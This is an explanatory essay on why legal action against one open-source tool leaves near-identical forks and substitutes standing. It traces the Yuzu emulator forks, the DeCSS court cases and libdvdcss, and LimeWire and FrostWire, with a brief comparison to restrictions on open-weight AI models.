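# Why enforcement against one open-source project leaves near-identical forks standing

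## Forks, copies and the legal means used against them

Open-source software comes with permission for anyone to copy, change and share its code. Companies and governments sometimes take legal action against an open-source program, often because people use it to get films, music or games without paying. This may well stop the program's developers while near-identical copies remain available from other people. Restrictions on open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, could face the same problem.

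A recent case is Yuzu, a program that let PCs and phones run Nintendo Switch games. Nintendo sued its developers in February 2024, and the two sides settled little more than a week later, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo DMCA Notice Wipes Out 8,535 Yuzu Repos, Mig Switch Also Targeted*. The developers agreed to pay $2.4 million, stopped work and handed the code to Nintendo, as PC Gamer's *Nintendo keeps playing DMCA whack-a-mole with Yuzu Switch emulator copies on Github* recounts. Yuzu closed in March 2024, but in the last days of October 2026 a developer released Eden-NX2, which descends from Yuzu's code. It could already run some games for the Switch 2, a console that did not exist when Nintendo sued, though TechSpot's *Nintendo tried to kill Switch emulation* (2026) described it as early and experimental.

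### Why authors cannot recall a copy

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program. Developers keep the code and the history of every change in a repository, usually on a code host such as GitHub. Anyone who downloads a full copy of the repository normally gets the history too, so the copy is as good a starting point for further work as the original.

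Copyright would ordinarily forbid most of this copying, but an open-source licence gives the authors' permission for it. Le Bottin Linux's software directory entry *Eden* (2026) lists Eden, the emulator from which Eden-NX2 derives, under the GPL-3 licence. Licences of this family let anyone copy, modify and redistribute the code, on condition that they pass on the source and the same permissions. People who already hold a copy and follow the terms keep their permission even if the authors delete their repository, abandon the project, publish the next version on stricter terms or sell their copyright. Yuzu's developers could therefore give Nintendo the code, but they could not give it control over other people's copies.

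Authors who release a program under the GPL can waive only their own rights. If the program violates someone else's rights, a GPL notice at the top of each file is no defence.

A fork is a copy of a project's code that someone else controls and may develop separately. GitHub lets a user make one in a few clicks and records which repository it came from. All the copies recorded as coming from one parent, directly or through other forks, make up its fork network. A re-upload is a copy that someone posts with no recorded link to the original. A host can list forks from its own records, but someone has to search for re-uploads. Fans made both kinds of copy of Yuzu. PC Gamer describes some forking the code on GitHub before the closure and others backing it up on different hosts.

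A substitute does the same job for the user as the original tool, whether or not the two share code. Ryujinx, a Switch emulator that a developer known as gdkchan launched in 2017, was a substitute for Yuzu. Eden is both a fork of Yuzu and a substitute for it.

A copy of the code doesn't guarantee an active project, because nothing in the licence obliges anyone to fix bugs. By the time Nintendo launched the Switch 2, most of the Yuzu forks that appeared after the lawsuit had "long evaporated", according to Read Only Memo's *In the shadow of the Switch 2's launch*. Sudachi survived with infrequent updates, and Eden was the newcomer.

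### Copying a work and breaking a lock

A rights holder can challenge an open-source tool on two different grounds. The first is infringement, which applies when the repository contains material copied from a protected work, such as a company's leaked source code. The second is circumvention, which applies when the tool gets past a technical lock on protected works, even if its developers wrote all the code themselves. A handbook chapter titled *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* illustrates the difference with an encrypted DVD. If someone cracks the encryption with home-made software and copies the film, the studio has two claims, one for the copying and one for the cracking.

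Claims against emulators rest mostly on the second ground, circumvention. An emulator written from scratch contains none of the console maker's code, so a claim that the code itself infringes has little basis. When Nintendo had GitHub remove more than 400 repositories in August 2026, it argued that Switch emulators get around its protection measures and so let people run illegal copies of games (Gangwar, 2026, *Nintendo just went nuclear on Switch emulators (again)*).

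That argument rests on the anti-circumvention rule, Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The text, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans the act of circumventing a measure that controls access to a protected work. It separately bans making, offering to the public, providing or otherwise trafficking in tools for the purpose. A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests:

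1. Its makers designed or produced it primarily to circumvent such a measure.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent" the measure.
3. The supplier markets it for use in circumventing, or someone acting in concert with the supplier does so with the supplier's knowledge.

A parallel passage applies the same tests to tools that defeat copy controls rather than access controls. Congress banned these tools but not the act of defeating a copy control. According to the handbook chapter, this was a way to preserve fair use for people who had acquired a work lawfully.

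The first two tests, primary design and limited purpose, mostly concern the software itself, so a faithful fork will tend to get the same result as its parent. The third test, marketing, concerns the supplier's conduct. If two people offer identical code, and one promotes it as a way to play pirated games while the other doesn't mention that use, only the first fails the marketing test.

The definitions favour the rights holder. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, a user needs information or a process applied with the owner's authority to get at the work; the lock does not have to be hard to break. Emulator developers would naturally turn to the exception for making independently created programs work with other programs, but it applies only as far as the means are necessary for that purpose and involve no infringement. Every three years the Librarian of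 Congress may also exempt users of particular classes of works. Those exemptions cover the user's act but give suppliers no defence, so a person who is allowed to break a lock may have no lawful source for the tool.

### Four means of enforcement, from the cheapest up

A takedown notice is a formal demand that a host remove material. The sender identifies the protected work and the web address of the offending copy, gives contact details, states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and signs. No judge reviews the notice. For a circumvention claim, GitHub also asks the sender to explain what the protection measure is, how it controls access and how the project bypasses it, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for the resulting damages. But the effort per copy can be very small. In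 2025 GitHub processed 2,661 notices affecting 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. That is about 18 repositories per notice, though a few bulk complaints probably inflate the average. A notice applies only to the host that receives it.

The next method is a private agreement, in which the rights holder persuades a developer to stop. Ryujinx ended this way in the autumn of 2024, when gdkchan took the project down after what Cpt.Jank, in *Ryujinx Switch Emulator May Live On in Posthumous Project Fork*, calls a "mysterious offer" from Nintendo. People could only speculate about whether Nintendo paid gdkchan, so this method's place in a ranking by cost is a guess; a generous enough offer would cost more than a lawsuit. A private agreement spares the rights holder a public fight but binds only the people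 who agree to it, and a fork of Ryujinx appeared within weeks.

A civil suit is far slower and more expensive, but for violations of Section 1201 a judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to stop, and can have the devices and products involved impounded or destroyed. The rights holder may claim either its actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product or offer. If a court counted every download separately, a developer could owe between $2 million and $25 million for 10,000 downloads, which partly explains why small teams settle.

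An injunction binds the defendants and those acting in concert with them, so it does not bind someone who copied the code earlier and works independently. A suit can still make later takedown notices easier to write. In November 2026 Nintendo asked GitHub to remove Citron Neo, another fork of Yuzu, citing its case against Yuzu's developers in support, according to Parker (2026), in *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects*. GitHub removed 71 repositories in response to that notice.

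The most severe penalties are criminal, and only the government can bring charges. Section 1204 allows up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and double that for a later one. It applies only to people who violate the rule wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Gary Bowser of Team Xecuter, a group associated with chips that let a Switch run unauthorised programs, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2022. A hobbyist who writes a free tool and earns nothing from it is much harder to prosecute.

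### The host in the middle

Most of this enforcement goes through an intermediary, a business between the maker of a tool and its users. Code hosts have a particular reason to cooperate because they store the uploads of millions of strangers, and copyright infringement can carry statutory damages of up to $150,000 per claim, according to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*.

Section 512 of the copyright statute, published on the US government's site govinfo, gives hosts a safe harbour from damages for infringing material that users store with them. To qualify, a host must not have known of the infringement, must remove the material promptly once it learns of the infringement or receives a valid notice, and must not profit directly from infringing activity that it could control. It must also designate an agent to receive notices and have a policy for terminating the accounts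 of repeat infringers. A host that wants this protection has little reason to weigh the merits of an ordinary infringement notice. GitHub says it checks whether the notice meets the legal requirements and leaves the rest to the parties.

A user can contest a removal by sending the host a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the material was removed through mistake or misidentification. The host passes it to the complainant and must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it, unless the complainant first files a lawsuit. The process is nominally quick and free, but the developer must supply a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court and agree to receive legal papers from the complainant. A pseudonymous volunteer who does this becomes easier for Nintendo to sue, so the lack of a counter-notice tells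 us little about whether the original notice was sound.

Circumvention claims don't fit the notice-and-takedown system well, because the safe harbour protects against liability "for infringement of copyright" and supplying a circumvention tool is a separate violation. GitHub handles these claims under a separate procedure. Lawyers and engineers examine the claim, and GitHub contacts the repository's owner before disabling anything. If the reviewers cannot tell whether the claim is valid, the code stays up. GitHub received 645 of these claims in 2025.

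The pressure on hosts has also eased somewhat. On March 25, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended that infringement, either by inducing it or by tailoring the service to it, and that knowledge alone is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that the safe harbours are optional defences, so a provider facing little liability has less need of them. GitHub called the decision a "landmark victory" but still carried out Nintendo's removals in August and November. One likely reason is that *Cox* concerned infringement by users, while Section 1201 forbids anyone to "provide" a circumvention tool, so a host that knowingly kept one online might itself be liable.

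### Losing a host, losing developers, losing users

Suppression here means that a tool loses its hosting (a service that distributed it takes it down), its development (nobody maintains it any longer) or its use (people stop running it, or it no longer works). A takedown notice affects hosting, while agreements and lawsuits mainly affect development. None of them deletes the program from the computers of people who already have it.

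Eden kept publishing releases after losing two of its distribution channels. Google's Play Store removed the emulator after an automated notice from Nintendo, and the team's appeals had failed by the time Android Authority reported on the removal. The developers still released version 0.1.0 in January 2026, and Android Authority's *The best Switch emulator now runs Metroid Prime 4* (2026) credited it with better compatibility. Eden lost its place on GitHub in March, but this did less damage than it might have because the team already did most of its development on its own Git server. In May it issued a first-anniversary release. Android Authority's *This great Switch emulator on Android just got its one-year anniversary update* (2026) lists a built-in updater among the additions, which makes users less dependent on an app store for later versions. Gangwar found the program still available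 to download in August. These releases and working downloads are only indirect evidence of continued use, since they don't show how many users Eden has, but a project that had lost its audience would be unlikely to keep up that pace.

Suyu, another fork of Yuzu, lost more. In August 2026 GitHub disabled its whole network of 311 repositories, and in September the developers ended the project. Their final release was version 0.04, which *Popular Switch Gaming Emulator Hits Native PC Speeds In Final Update* (Harper, 2026) rated the best-performing Switch emulator yet. People who have that build can keep using it, but the team that made it will release no further fixes.

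## Why court orders against DeCSS left other DVD decryption software available

Film studios faced the problem of surviving copies more than twenty years before Nintendo sued Yuzu's developers. DeCSS, a free program that let people copy films from DVDs, appeared online in October 1999. Two civil suits in the United States and a prosecution in Norway followed. The studios won a permanent injunction in New York, but VideoLAN, a French non-profit, still offers software that decrypts the same discs.

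### From one teenager's website to hundreds

DVDs went on sale in 1997 with encryption called the Content Scramble System (CSS). A player needs the right keys to show an encrypted film, and manufacturers could get keys only under a licence. To control what players could do, the licence required manufacturers to keep the keys secret and barred them from building equipment whose output would help people copy discs. They paid no royalties, only an administrative fee of about $9,200 for each category of product, according to the New York trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000).

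In September 1999 nobody had yet released a licensed DVD player for Linux, a free operating system. Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online took apart a licensed Windows player to learn how it decrypted discs, then wrote DeCSS. The program saved a decrypted copy of a film to the computer's hard drive. The studios' expert made such a copy in 20 to 45 minutes, and Judge Kaplan found its quality virtually identical to the original. Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux. DeCSS ran only on Windows because, he said, Linux could not yet read the file system on the discs. Kaplan had doubts about this account but did not need to settle the matter.

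Johansen's program, DeCSS, was online by October 6, 1999, and its source code followed about three weeks later. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) records that industry lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers in November, and that about 25 of the sites came down. The opinion also records that by late December the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed CSS, had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries that had carried DeCSS or linked to it, and that about 93 still did.

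Programmers responded to DVD CCA's lawsuit by spreading the code further. Some brought diskettes to the courthouse, and others printed parts of the program on T-shirts.

### The New York injunction

Eight studios brought their own case in January 2000 under Section 1201's ban on supplying circumvention tools. Their main target was Eric Corley, publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, who had posted DeCSS on the magazine's website with an article about it. Two other defendants settled. Within days of the filing, Judge Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial. Corley took the program down but kept a list of links to other sites that had it, and urged readers to post more copies. By July the list had grown to nearly five hundred sites.

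Kaplan ruled for the studios in August. He held that DeCSS failed the primary-design test, and that it made no difference whether its authors had wanted a Linux player or how easily they had broken CSS. He then extended the ban to links, with a limit to protect ordinary web publishing. The studios had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link:

- knew that the program was on the other site,
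- knew that it was a circumvention tool that nobody could lawfully offer, and
- created or kept the link in order to spread it.

Kaplan explained that a ban on linking would matter mainly for foreign sites. The studios could sue an American site directly, so banning links to it would add little, but a US court might be unable to reach a foreign site. Even if the court could not remove copies there, it could stop Corley from sending his readers to them.

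Corley argued that any injunction was futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this possibility had troubled him. He rejected the argument partly because it would encourage defendants to defeat injunctions by persuading enough other people to break the same law. He also said that an injunction addresses the harm that a particular defendant threatens to do, so a court can forbid someone from burning a neighbour's pasture even if a wildfire is already approaching. Kaplan hoped that the ruling would deter other people, but he did not need to find that it would make DeCSS hard to get.

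### Code as speech, and as a tool

On appeal Corley relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In November 2001 the US Second Circuit Court of Appeals (2001) agreed that computer code can be speech. Programmers read code and learn from it, much as musicians read scores, and a text doesn't lose protection just because few people understand it.

But the judges held that code, unlike a recipe, can produce a result without its user understanding it or doing much work. Someone who has never read a line of a program can use it to decrypt a film with one click, whereas a cook has to understand the recipe and make the dish. A group of computer scientists objected that code is as passive as a cake recipe until a human runs it. The court thought a click was too small a human contribution to make the whole program pure expression.

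The court therefore treated the ban as content-neutral, meaning that the government's reason for it had nothing to do with the ideas the code expressed. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan engraved on it. A law against skeleton keys does not become censorship because one of them carries a slogan. A content-neutral rule must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It need not be the least restrictive rule available, so the court did not require Congress to punish only the people who broke the encryption. Under the same reasoning, a restriction on publishing AI model weights would be easier to defend if it were aimed at what the weights do.

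The appeal judges quoted with approval Kaplan's explanation of why the law could restrict the program before anyone misused it. Every person who received DeCSS could pass on a perfect copy, so by the time a studio found someone misusing it, the program would already have spread widely. Corley had argued that such easy copying made an injunction pointless, but the court treated it as a reason to act early and upheld the bans on both posting and linking.

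### A secret that too many people knew

DVD CCA's California suit, filed on December 27, 1999, was based on trade secret law. It named 21 people, including Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user who had posted DeCSS on a website. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. DVD CCA said that DeCSS contained trade secrets about CSS that someone had obtained by breaching a software licence.

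The trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in January 2000, reasoning, as Kaplan later would, that refusing it would encourage people to publish stolen secrets as quickly and widely as possible. An appeal court reversed the order in 2001 on free-speech grounds. The California Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), holding that freedom of speech did not bar the injunction if trade secret law supported it. It sent the case back to the lower court to determine whether trade secret law did.

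In February 2004 the California Court of Appeal decided that the evidence did not justify a preliminary injunction against Bunner. If the information in DeCSS was already common knowledge when he posted the program, he had disclosed no secret. If it became common knowledge later, but before the trial judge acted, an order against disclosure could no longer keep it secret. DVD CCA had no evidence of when Bunner first posted DeCSS. News sites had been telling readers since the first week of November 1999 that they could download it, and DVD CCA took nearly two more months to sue.

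The court recognized that a secret posted on the internet may survive if the posting is obscure or disappears quickly. DeCSS lost trade secret protection because an eager audience had copied it widely before the lawsuit. The decision was not a final judgment on the merits. DVD CCA had already tried to drop the case, but the judges ruled anyway because the question was likely to come up again.

Wide publication defeated the injunction in California but not the one in New York. A trade secret claim depends on secrecy, which publication can end for everybody at once. Section 1201 forbids supplying the tool, even if many others have already supplied it. A rights holder with a Section 1201 claim can therefore still win after the tool has spread, but has to win against one supplier at a time.

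### Defendants in other places

Matthew Pavlovich, another defendant in the California suit, lived in Texas. As a student in Indiana, he had led LiVid, a project to improve DVD support on Linux, which posted the DeCSS source code on its website. He had no home, job, property or customers in California, but DVD CCA argued that he knew his conduct would hurt the film and computer industries there.

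In November 2002, the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this knowledge was not enough. Justice Janice Rogers Brown (2002) wrote for the majority in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* that a defendant must have aimed the conduct at California, and that a website which merely displayed information to any visitor did not show this. Otherwise, she reasoned, a student in Australia who shared a copying program with classmates would have to answer for it in a California court. The dissenters thought Pavlovich had targeted whole industries, and that one suit against all the defendants made more sense than a separate suit in each defendant's home state.

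Brown stressed that DVD CCA could still sue in Indiana or Texas. The ruling did not give Pavlovich a right to publish DeCSS, but it made scattered volunteers more expensive to sue. DVD CCA might need a separate case against each one, and each could keep a copy online in the meantime.

Courts outside the United States could reach a different outcome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped defend Corley and Bunner, reported in *Norwegian Teenager Jon Johansen Acquitted in DVD Case* (2003) that Norway's economic crime unit charged Johansen after a request from the Motion Picture Association of America. An Oslo court acquitted him on January 7, 2003. The prosecutors appealed, and on December 22 a panel of seven judges and experts acquitted him again. The panel unanimously found that he could copy DVDs he had bought legally, according to the Reuters story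 *Oslo Court OKs Personal Copying of DVDs* in the Los Angeles Times.

The remaining charge was that Johansen had helped other people copy films illegally. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the prosecutors had not proved that anyone used DeCSS on unlawfully acquired films. The court accepted that someone might do so, but held that this possibility could not make publishing the program a crime as long as it also had a lawful use. In New York, Corley had lost even though DeCSS had a lawful use.

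Johansen's acquittals are weaker evidence of a safe haven than they look, because the courts applied the law as it stood when he published DeCSS in 1999. A 2001 European Union directive required member states to restrict circumvention devices, and Norway was changing its law too. After the first acquittal, the European Audiovisual Observatory warned that the result might have been different under the newer rules.

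### Whom an injunction binds

Even in the United States, the New York injunction applied to very few people. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits who must obey an injunction, and the final order signed by Kaplan follows its wording closely. It covers people in three positions, and only if they have actual notice of the order:

1. **The parties.** These were Corley and his company, 2600 Enterprises.
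2. **Their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys.** Corley could not get round the order by having an employee upload DeCSS.
3. **Anyone else in active concert or participation with them.** A friend who knew of the order and agreed to host the program on Corley's behalf would be in contempt of court.

The order defined DeCSS broadly, as any program, file or device that can decrypt CSS and permits copying, whoever wrote it. Corley therefore could not comply by deleting Johansen's program and posting a substitute. But the order bound only a narrow set of people, and the definition applied only to them.

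A programmer in another country could read about Corley's defeat, write a different DVD decryption program and publish it without breaching the injunction, even though the program does the same thing as the software Corley is forbidden to distribute. The programmer was not a party to the case and does not work for Corley or 2600 Enterprises. The programmer may well have notice of the order, but notice is not enough without some cooperation with Corley.

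Judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of this limit in *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a patent case about a man who had worked for a business under an injunction and later set up on his own. Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". Doing so would be unfair to people who were never in the case, because they have had no chance to dispute the claim and might have a defence that the original defendant lacked.

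None of this makes the programmer's conduct legal. The studios could bring a new case and cite the first judgment as precedent, but they would have to identify the programmer, find a court with jurisdiction and prove a violation. If the programmer and the server were both abroad, the studios might then need a foreign court to enforce any judgment they won.

The studios could argue that people who copied DeCSS at Corley's request acted in concert with him, but many of them had their own reasons for spreading the code, and the studios would have to prove the connection person by person. The studios did not even claim that Corley's own campaign for more copies had breached the preliminary injunction.

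### A library from Paris

VideoLAN was in much the same position as that imaginary programmer. It began as a student project at the École Centrale, an engineering school in Paris, and is best known for VLC, a free media player. VLC plays encrypted DVDs using libdvdcss, VideoLAN's decryption library, which other programs can also use. Libdvdcss is therefore a substitute for DeCSS, although it is built into players, whereas DeCSS was a stand-alone copying program.

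VideoLAN distributed libdvdcss openly. The software directory entry *Libdvdcss* lists a stable version from August 2002, about eighteen months after VideoLAN began releasing its software under the GPL. VideoLAN's *Release* (2003) announced another version in June 2003 and described libdvdcss as a DVD decryption library used by VLC and many other players. At that time, the appeal in Johansen's case was pending and the New York injunction had been in force for nearly three years.

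French law gave VideoLAN a better argument than Corley had. France, where libdvdcss comes from, adopted its own rule against circumvention tools in 2006 to carry out the European directive, but the statute also provides that protection measures must not prevent programs from working together. VideoLAN can argue that its library exists so that independent players can read DVDs. Corley tried the narrower American exception for reverse engineering and lost. No court is known to have decided whether the French provision protects libdvdcss, and as of June 2022 there was no known legal challenge to the library anywhere.

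VideoLAN still offers version 1.5.0 of the library from its own servers, as finished releases and as a public repository with the full source code.

American law has still affected how people get libdvdcss. Many versions of Linux, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, leave it out because they worry about laws like the DMCA, while others, such as Arch Linux, include it. No injunction bound any of these distributors. Debian and Ubuntu supply a small helper package that downloads the source code from VideoLAN and builds the library on the user's own computer. This adds a step for the user, but the distributor never hosts the decryption code.

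### Why the companies lost and VideoLAN was left alone

Courts did stop two American companies that sold DVD copying software. 321 Studios sold DVD X Copy in ordinary shops. In February 2004, a federal judge in California ordered it to stop selling versions that could decrypt CSS, and the company closed that August. RealNetworks launched RealDVD in 2008. Although the company held a CSS licence and its program kept saved films encrypted and tied to the user's own computers, a judge in the same district blocked sales in 2009. RealNetworks settled the next year, paid $4.5 million towards the studios' legal costs and gave up the product.

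These dates make it hard to attribute libdvdcss's survival to the industry losing interest. DVD CCA tried to abandon its case against Bunner in early 2004, but only after the supposed secret had been public for four years. The studios beat 321 Studios in court at almost the same time and were still fighting RealNetworks in 2010. They also had a lot of revenue to protect, since DVDs brought in about 35 percent of Warner Brothers' worldwide home-video revenue in 2000, according to Kaplan. For at least eight years, then, the industry was suing over DVD copying but left libdvdcss alone. The later move from discs to streaming may well explain why nobody has pursued libdvdcss since, but it cannot explain those years.

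Money is a better explanation, although it doesn't account for the first lawsuits. Bunner and Pavlovich were hobbyists, and DVD CCA sought only a court order against them. The studios also sued Corley and did not recover their attorneys' fees. The industry still hoped to contain the program then, so it was worth suing people who had no money. Once containment had failed, suing another volunteer offered little, but suing a company could still achieve much because the company controlled the code, the sales and the staff who maintained the product. When 321 Studios stopped, no outsider had both the source code and permission to continue its work.

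Legal reach also matters, but it is hard to separate from money here because both companies were American and commercial, while VideoLAN is neither. Two other cases help separate them. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a web page called the *Gallery of CSS Descramblers*, which showed DeCSS in many forms. He testified for Corley and was well within reach of an American court, but he was never sued. Suing an academic over a page about free speech would have been awkward for other reasons, though. In 2014, by contrast, a New York court ordered American intermediaries to cut off domain names and payment services used by DVDFab, a Chinese seller of disc-copying software, in a case about Blu-ray encryption. The seller carried on under other addresses. A foreign business that needs payments from American customers is easier to disrupt than a foreign charity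 that gives its software away.

Most likely, the existing injunctions did not apply to VideoLAN because their legal reach was limited, and the studios did not seek a new one because they had little to gain. The studios' motive is an inference from whom they sued. A French court might have ruled against libdvdcss if the studios had asked it to, but by then the source code would have been on many computers outside France.

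## How promotion and purpose separated banned file-sharing programs from torrent clients

Corley lost the New York DVD case even though DeCSS had lawful uses, because Section 1201 bans tools designed mainly to break a lock. File-sharing programs copy files between computers without breaking a lock, so record companies and film studios had to use ordinary copyright law and argue that a program's distributor was responsible for what users copied. Lawful uses matter much more in that kind of case, and so does the way the distributor promotes the program. Several popular file-sharing programs shut down under legal pressure after 2000, while general-purpose torrent clients, which can transfer the same songs and films, stayed available.

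### What a torrent client does

BitTorrent is a method of distributing large files without a central server that stores them. Someone who wants to share a file uses a program called a torrent client to divide it into pieces and calculate a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes at all. The hashes go into a small torrent file, and anyone who opens that file in a client can join in:

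1. The client looks for other computers, called peers, that have some or all of the pieces. It gets their addresses from a server called a tracker or from a directory that the peers maintain among themselves.
2. It requests different pieces from different peers.
3. It calculates the hash of each piece that arrives. If the result doesn't match the torrent file, it discards the piece and asks for it again.
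4. It uploads the pieces it already has to other peers.

A matching hash shows that a piece is intact but doesn't identify the file's content, so the client handles a Linux installation disc and a pirated film in the same way. Users usually find torrent files on websites unconnected to the client's developers, so the developers can publish a complete program without offering a catalogue of films.

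### Video recorders and the lawful-use defence

American law on such products begins with the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued its maker, Sony, because viewers recorded television programmes without permission. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) that Sony was not liable. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a company may sell copying equipment, even knowing that some buyers will infringe, if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

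Recording a programme to watch it later was such a use. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that representatives of the four major American sports leagues did not object to it, and neither did the children's presenter Fred Rogers. The Court held that the practice was fair use even when the copyright owner objected.

The word "capable" makes this test easier to pass, because even uses that are still uncommon can count. Twenty-one years later Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three of the nine justices, listed peer-to-peer software (programs that connect users' computers directly) among the products the Betamax rule protects, alongside typewriters and photocopiers. He added that the rule does not protect descramblers, even if someone could in theory use one lawfully. A torrent client therefore starts with a defence that DeCSS did not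 have.

### The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast

Breyer was writing in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which Grokster and StreamCast relied on the Betamax rule and lost. Both companies gave away peer-to-peer programs. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of its users' songs and shut down in 2001 because it could not comply with an injunction. The newer programs had no central index, so their distributors could not see what people copied. Two lower courts ruled for the companies because the software had lawful uses and the companies lacked timely knowledge of specific infringements.

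The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice David Souter explained that the Betamax rule stops courts from presuming bad intent merely because a company sells a product it knows some people misuse. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is still liable for inducement, whatever lawful uses the product has.

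Much of the proof came from StreamCast's own documents. The company gave away a Napster-compatible program to collect the email addresses of Napster's users, and an executive wrote of capturing the "flood" of 32 million people who would need an alternative if a court closed Napster. A proposed advertisement read, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" There was less evidence against Grokster, but Grokster had put codes in its website to attract people searching for Napster.

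Neither Grokster nor StreamCast tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network. Both companies earned their money from advertisements inside their programs, so heavier use brought in more revenue. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted.

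The Court gave the most weight to the companies' marketing. A failure to filter could not by itself create liability if the product had substantial lawful uses, and advertising income alone would not prove intent. Both mattered because the marketing had already shown what the companies wanted. Souter thought it irrelevant whether StreamCast had ever published its proposed advertisements, since a draft showed the company's purpose just as well.

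Like the marketing test in Section 1201, inducement therefore depends on the distributor's conduct. The first distributor's emails, advertising and income do not prove the purpose of a fork's developers, so a rights holder has to prove that purpose separately.

### LimeWire and the programs made from it

LimeWire is an open-source example of this. Lime Wire LLC, a New York company, released the program in August 2000. The program searched for files on Gnutella, a network without a central index. The company published most of the program's code under the GPL. Thirteen record companies sued Lime Wire LLC in 2006.

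In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, an amended version of her May 2010 decision, Judge Kimba Wood (2011) found Lime Wire liable for inducing copyright infringement. From 2002 to 2006, the company bought Google advertisements that appeared when people searched for phrases such as "replacement napster" and "mp3 free download". Its staff tested the program by searching for Sinéad O'Connor's recording of *Nothing Compares 2 U*. Annual revenue grew from nearly $6 million in 2004 to an estimated $20 million in 2006.

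Lime Wire had built a filter for copyrighted files but left it off by default, while it used an active filter to stop people sharing songs they had bought from its own online shop. Wood quoted testimony that users would respond to filtering by switching to a program that did not filter, so Lime Wire had a commercial reason not to restrict its own program.

The record companies' expert estimated that 98.8 percent of download requests were for files that were copyrighted or very likely to be. Wood still refused to rule, without a trial, that LimeWire had no substantial lawful uses. Some people used it to share public-domain books or music that the performers wanted distributed free, and the evidence did not show how much such uses might grow. She did not need to settle that question because the company's conduct was enough to establish inducement.

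Few later defendants would leave such evidence. In *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman doubted that courts would often see another company pursue the customers of a service that copyright claims had closed. LimeWire fitted the pattern because it dated from the Napster years, and Goldman called it "a bit of an anachronism" in *LimeWire Smacked Down for Inducing Copyright Infringement*. Any company that started after 2005 could read the Grokster opinion and learn what to keep out of its emails, so a lack of evidence that a company intended to promote infringement may reflect a lawful purpose or just better legal advice.

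On October 26, 2010, Wood ordered the company to disable LimeWire's main functions (Associated Press, 2010). The company also had to disable file trading for people who already had the program and offer them a tool to uninstall it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010). By then, people had downloaded LimeWire an estimated 200 million times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LimeWire goes down, but where do its users go?* (2010).

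Lime Wire wanted to argue in the damages phase that other services would have induced the same infringement anyway. Judge Wood excluded the argument, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC* (2011). The company settled for $105 million in May 2011.

Within weeks of the injunction, anonymous developers released an unofficial version called LimeWire Pirate Edition. MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates* (2010) describes how they removed the program's dependence on the company's servers, disabled its remote settings and included paid-only features. Lime Wire wanted to show that it was not involved, so it got a court order against the website offering the program. The Pirate Edition lost its original host, but copies kept circulating over torrent networks. Its developers advertised piracy in its name, so a more innocent purpose than LimeWire's can't explain its survival.

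FrostWire, an earlier fork of LimeWire, is a better comparison. At the time of the injunction it used the same Gnutella network and much of the same code, so it offered nearly the same files. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, noted that FrostWire had no advertisements or paid version, and so had no substantial revenue. No court found that its team had run anything like Lime Wire's advertising campaign. Many LimeWire users moved to FrostWire, but in June 2011 its team announced that it would drop Gnutella, which was by then full of spam, and concentrate on BitTorrent.

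A plaintiff could have challenged FrostWire's purpose. By most accounts, its founders broke away because they feared that LimeWire would start blocking unlicensed files, which could have been presented as a deliberate refusal to filter. Later in 2011, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against the Florida company behind FrostWire over settings that could make people share private files by accident, and the company settled. The record companies could also have sued in the United States, but they would have had weaker evidence and less money to recover. FrostWire (2026) released version 7.0.3 in March, and the project is still in development.

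### Two programs on one network

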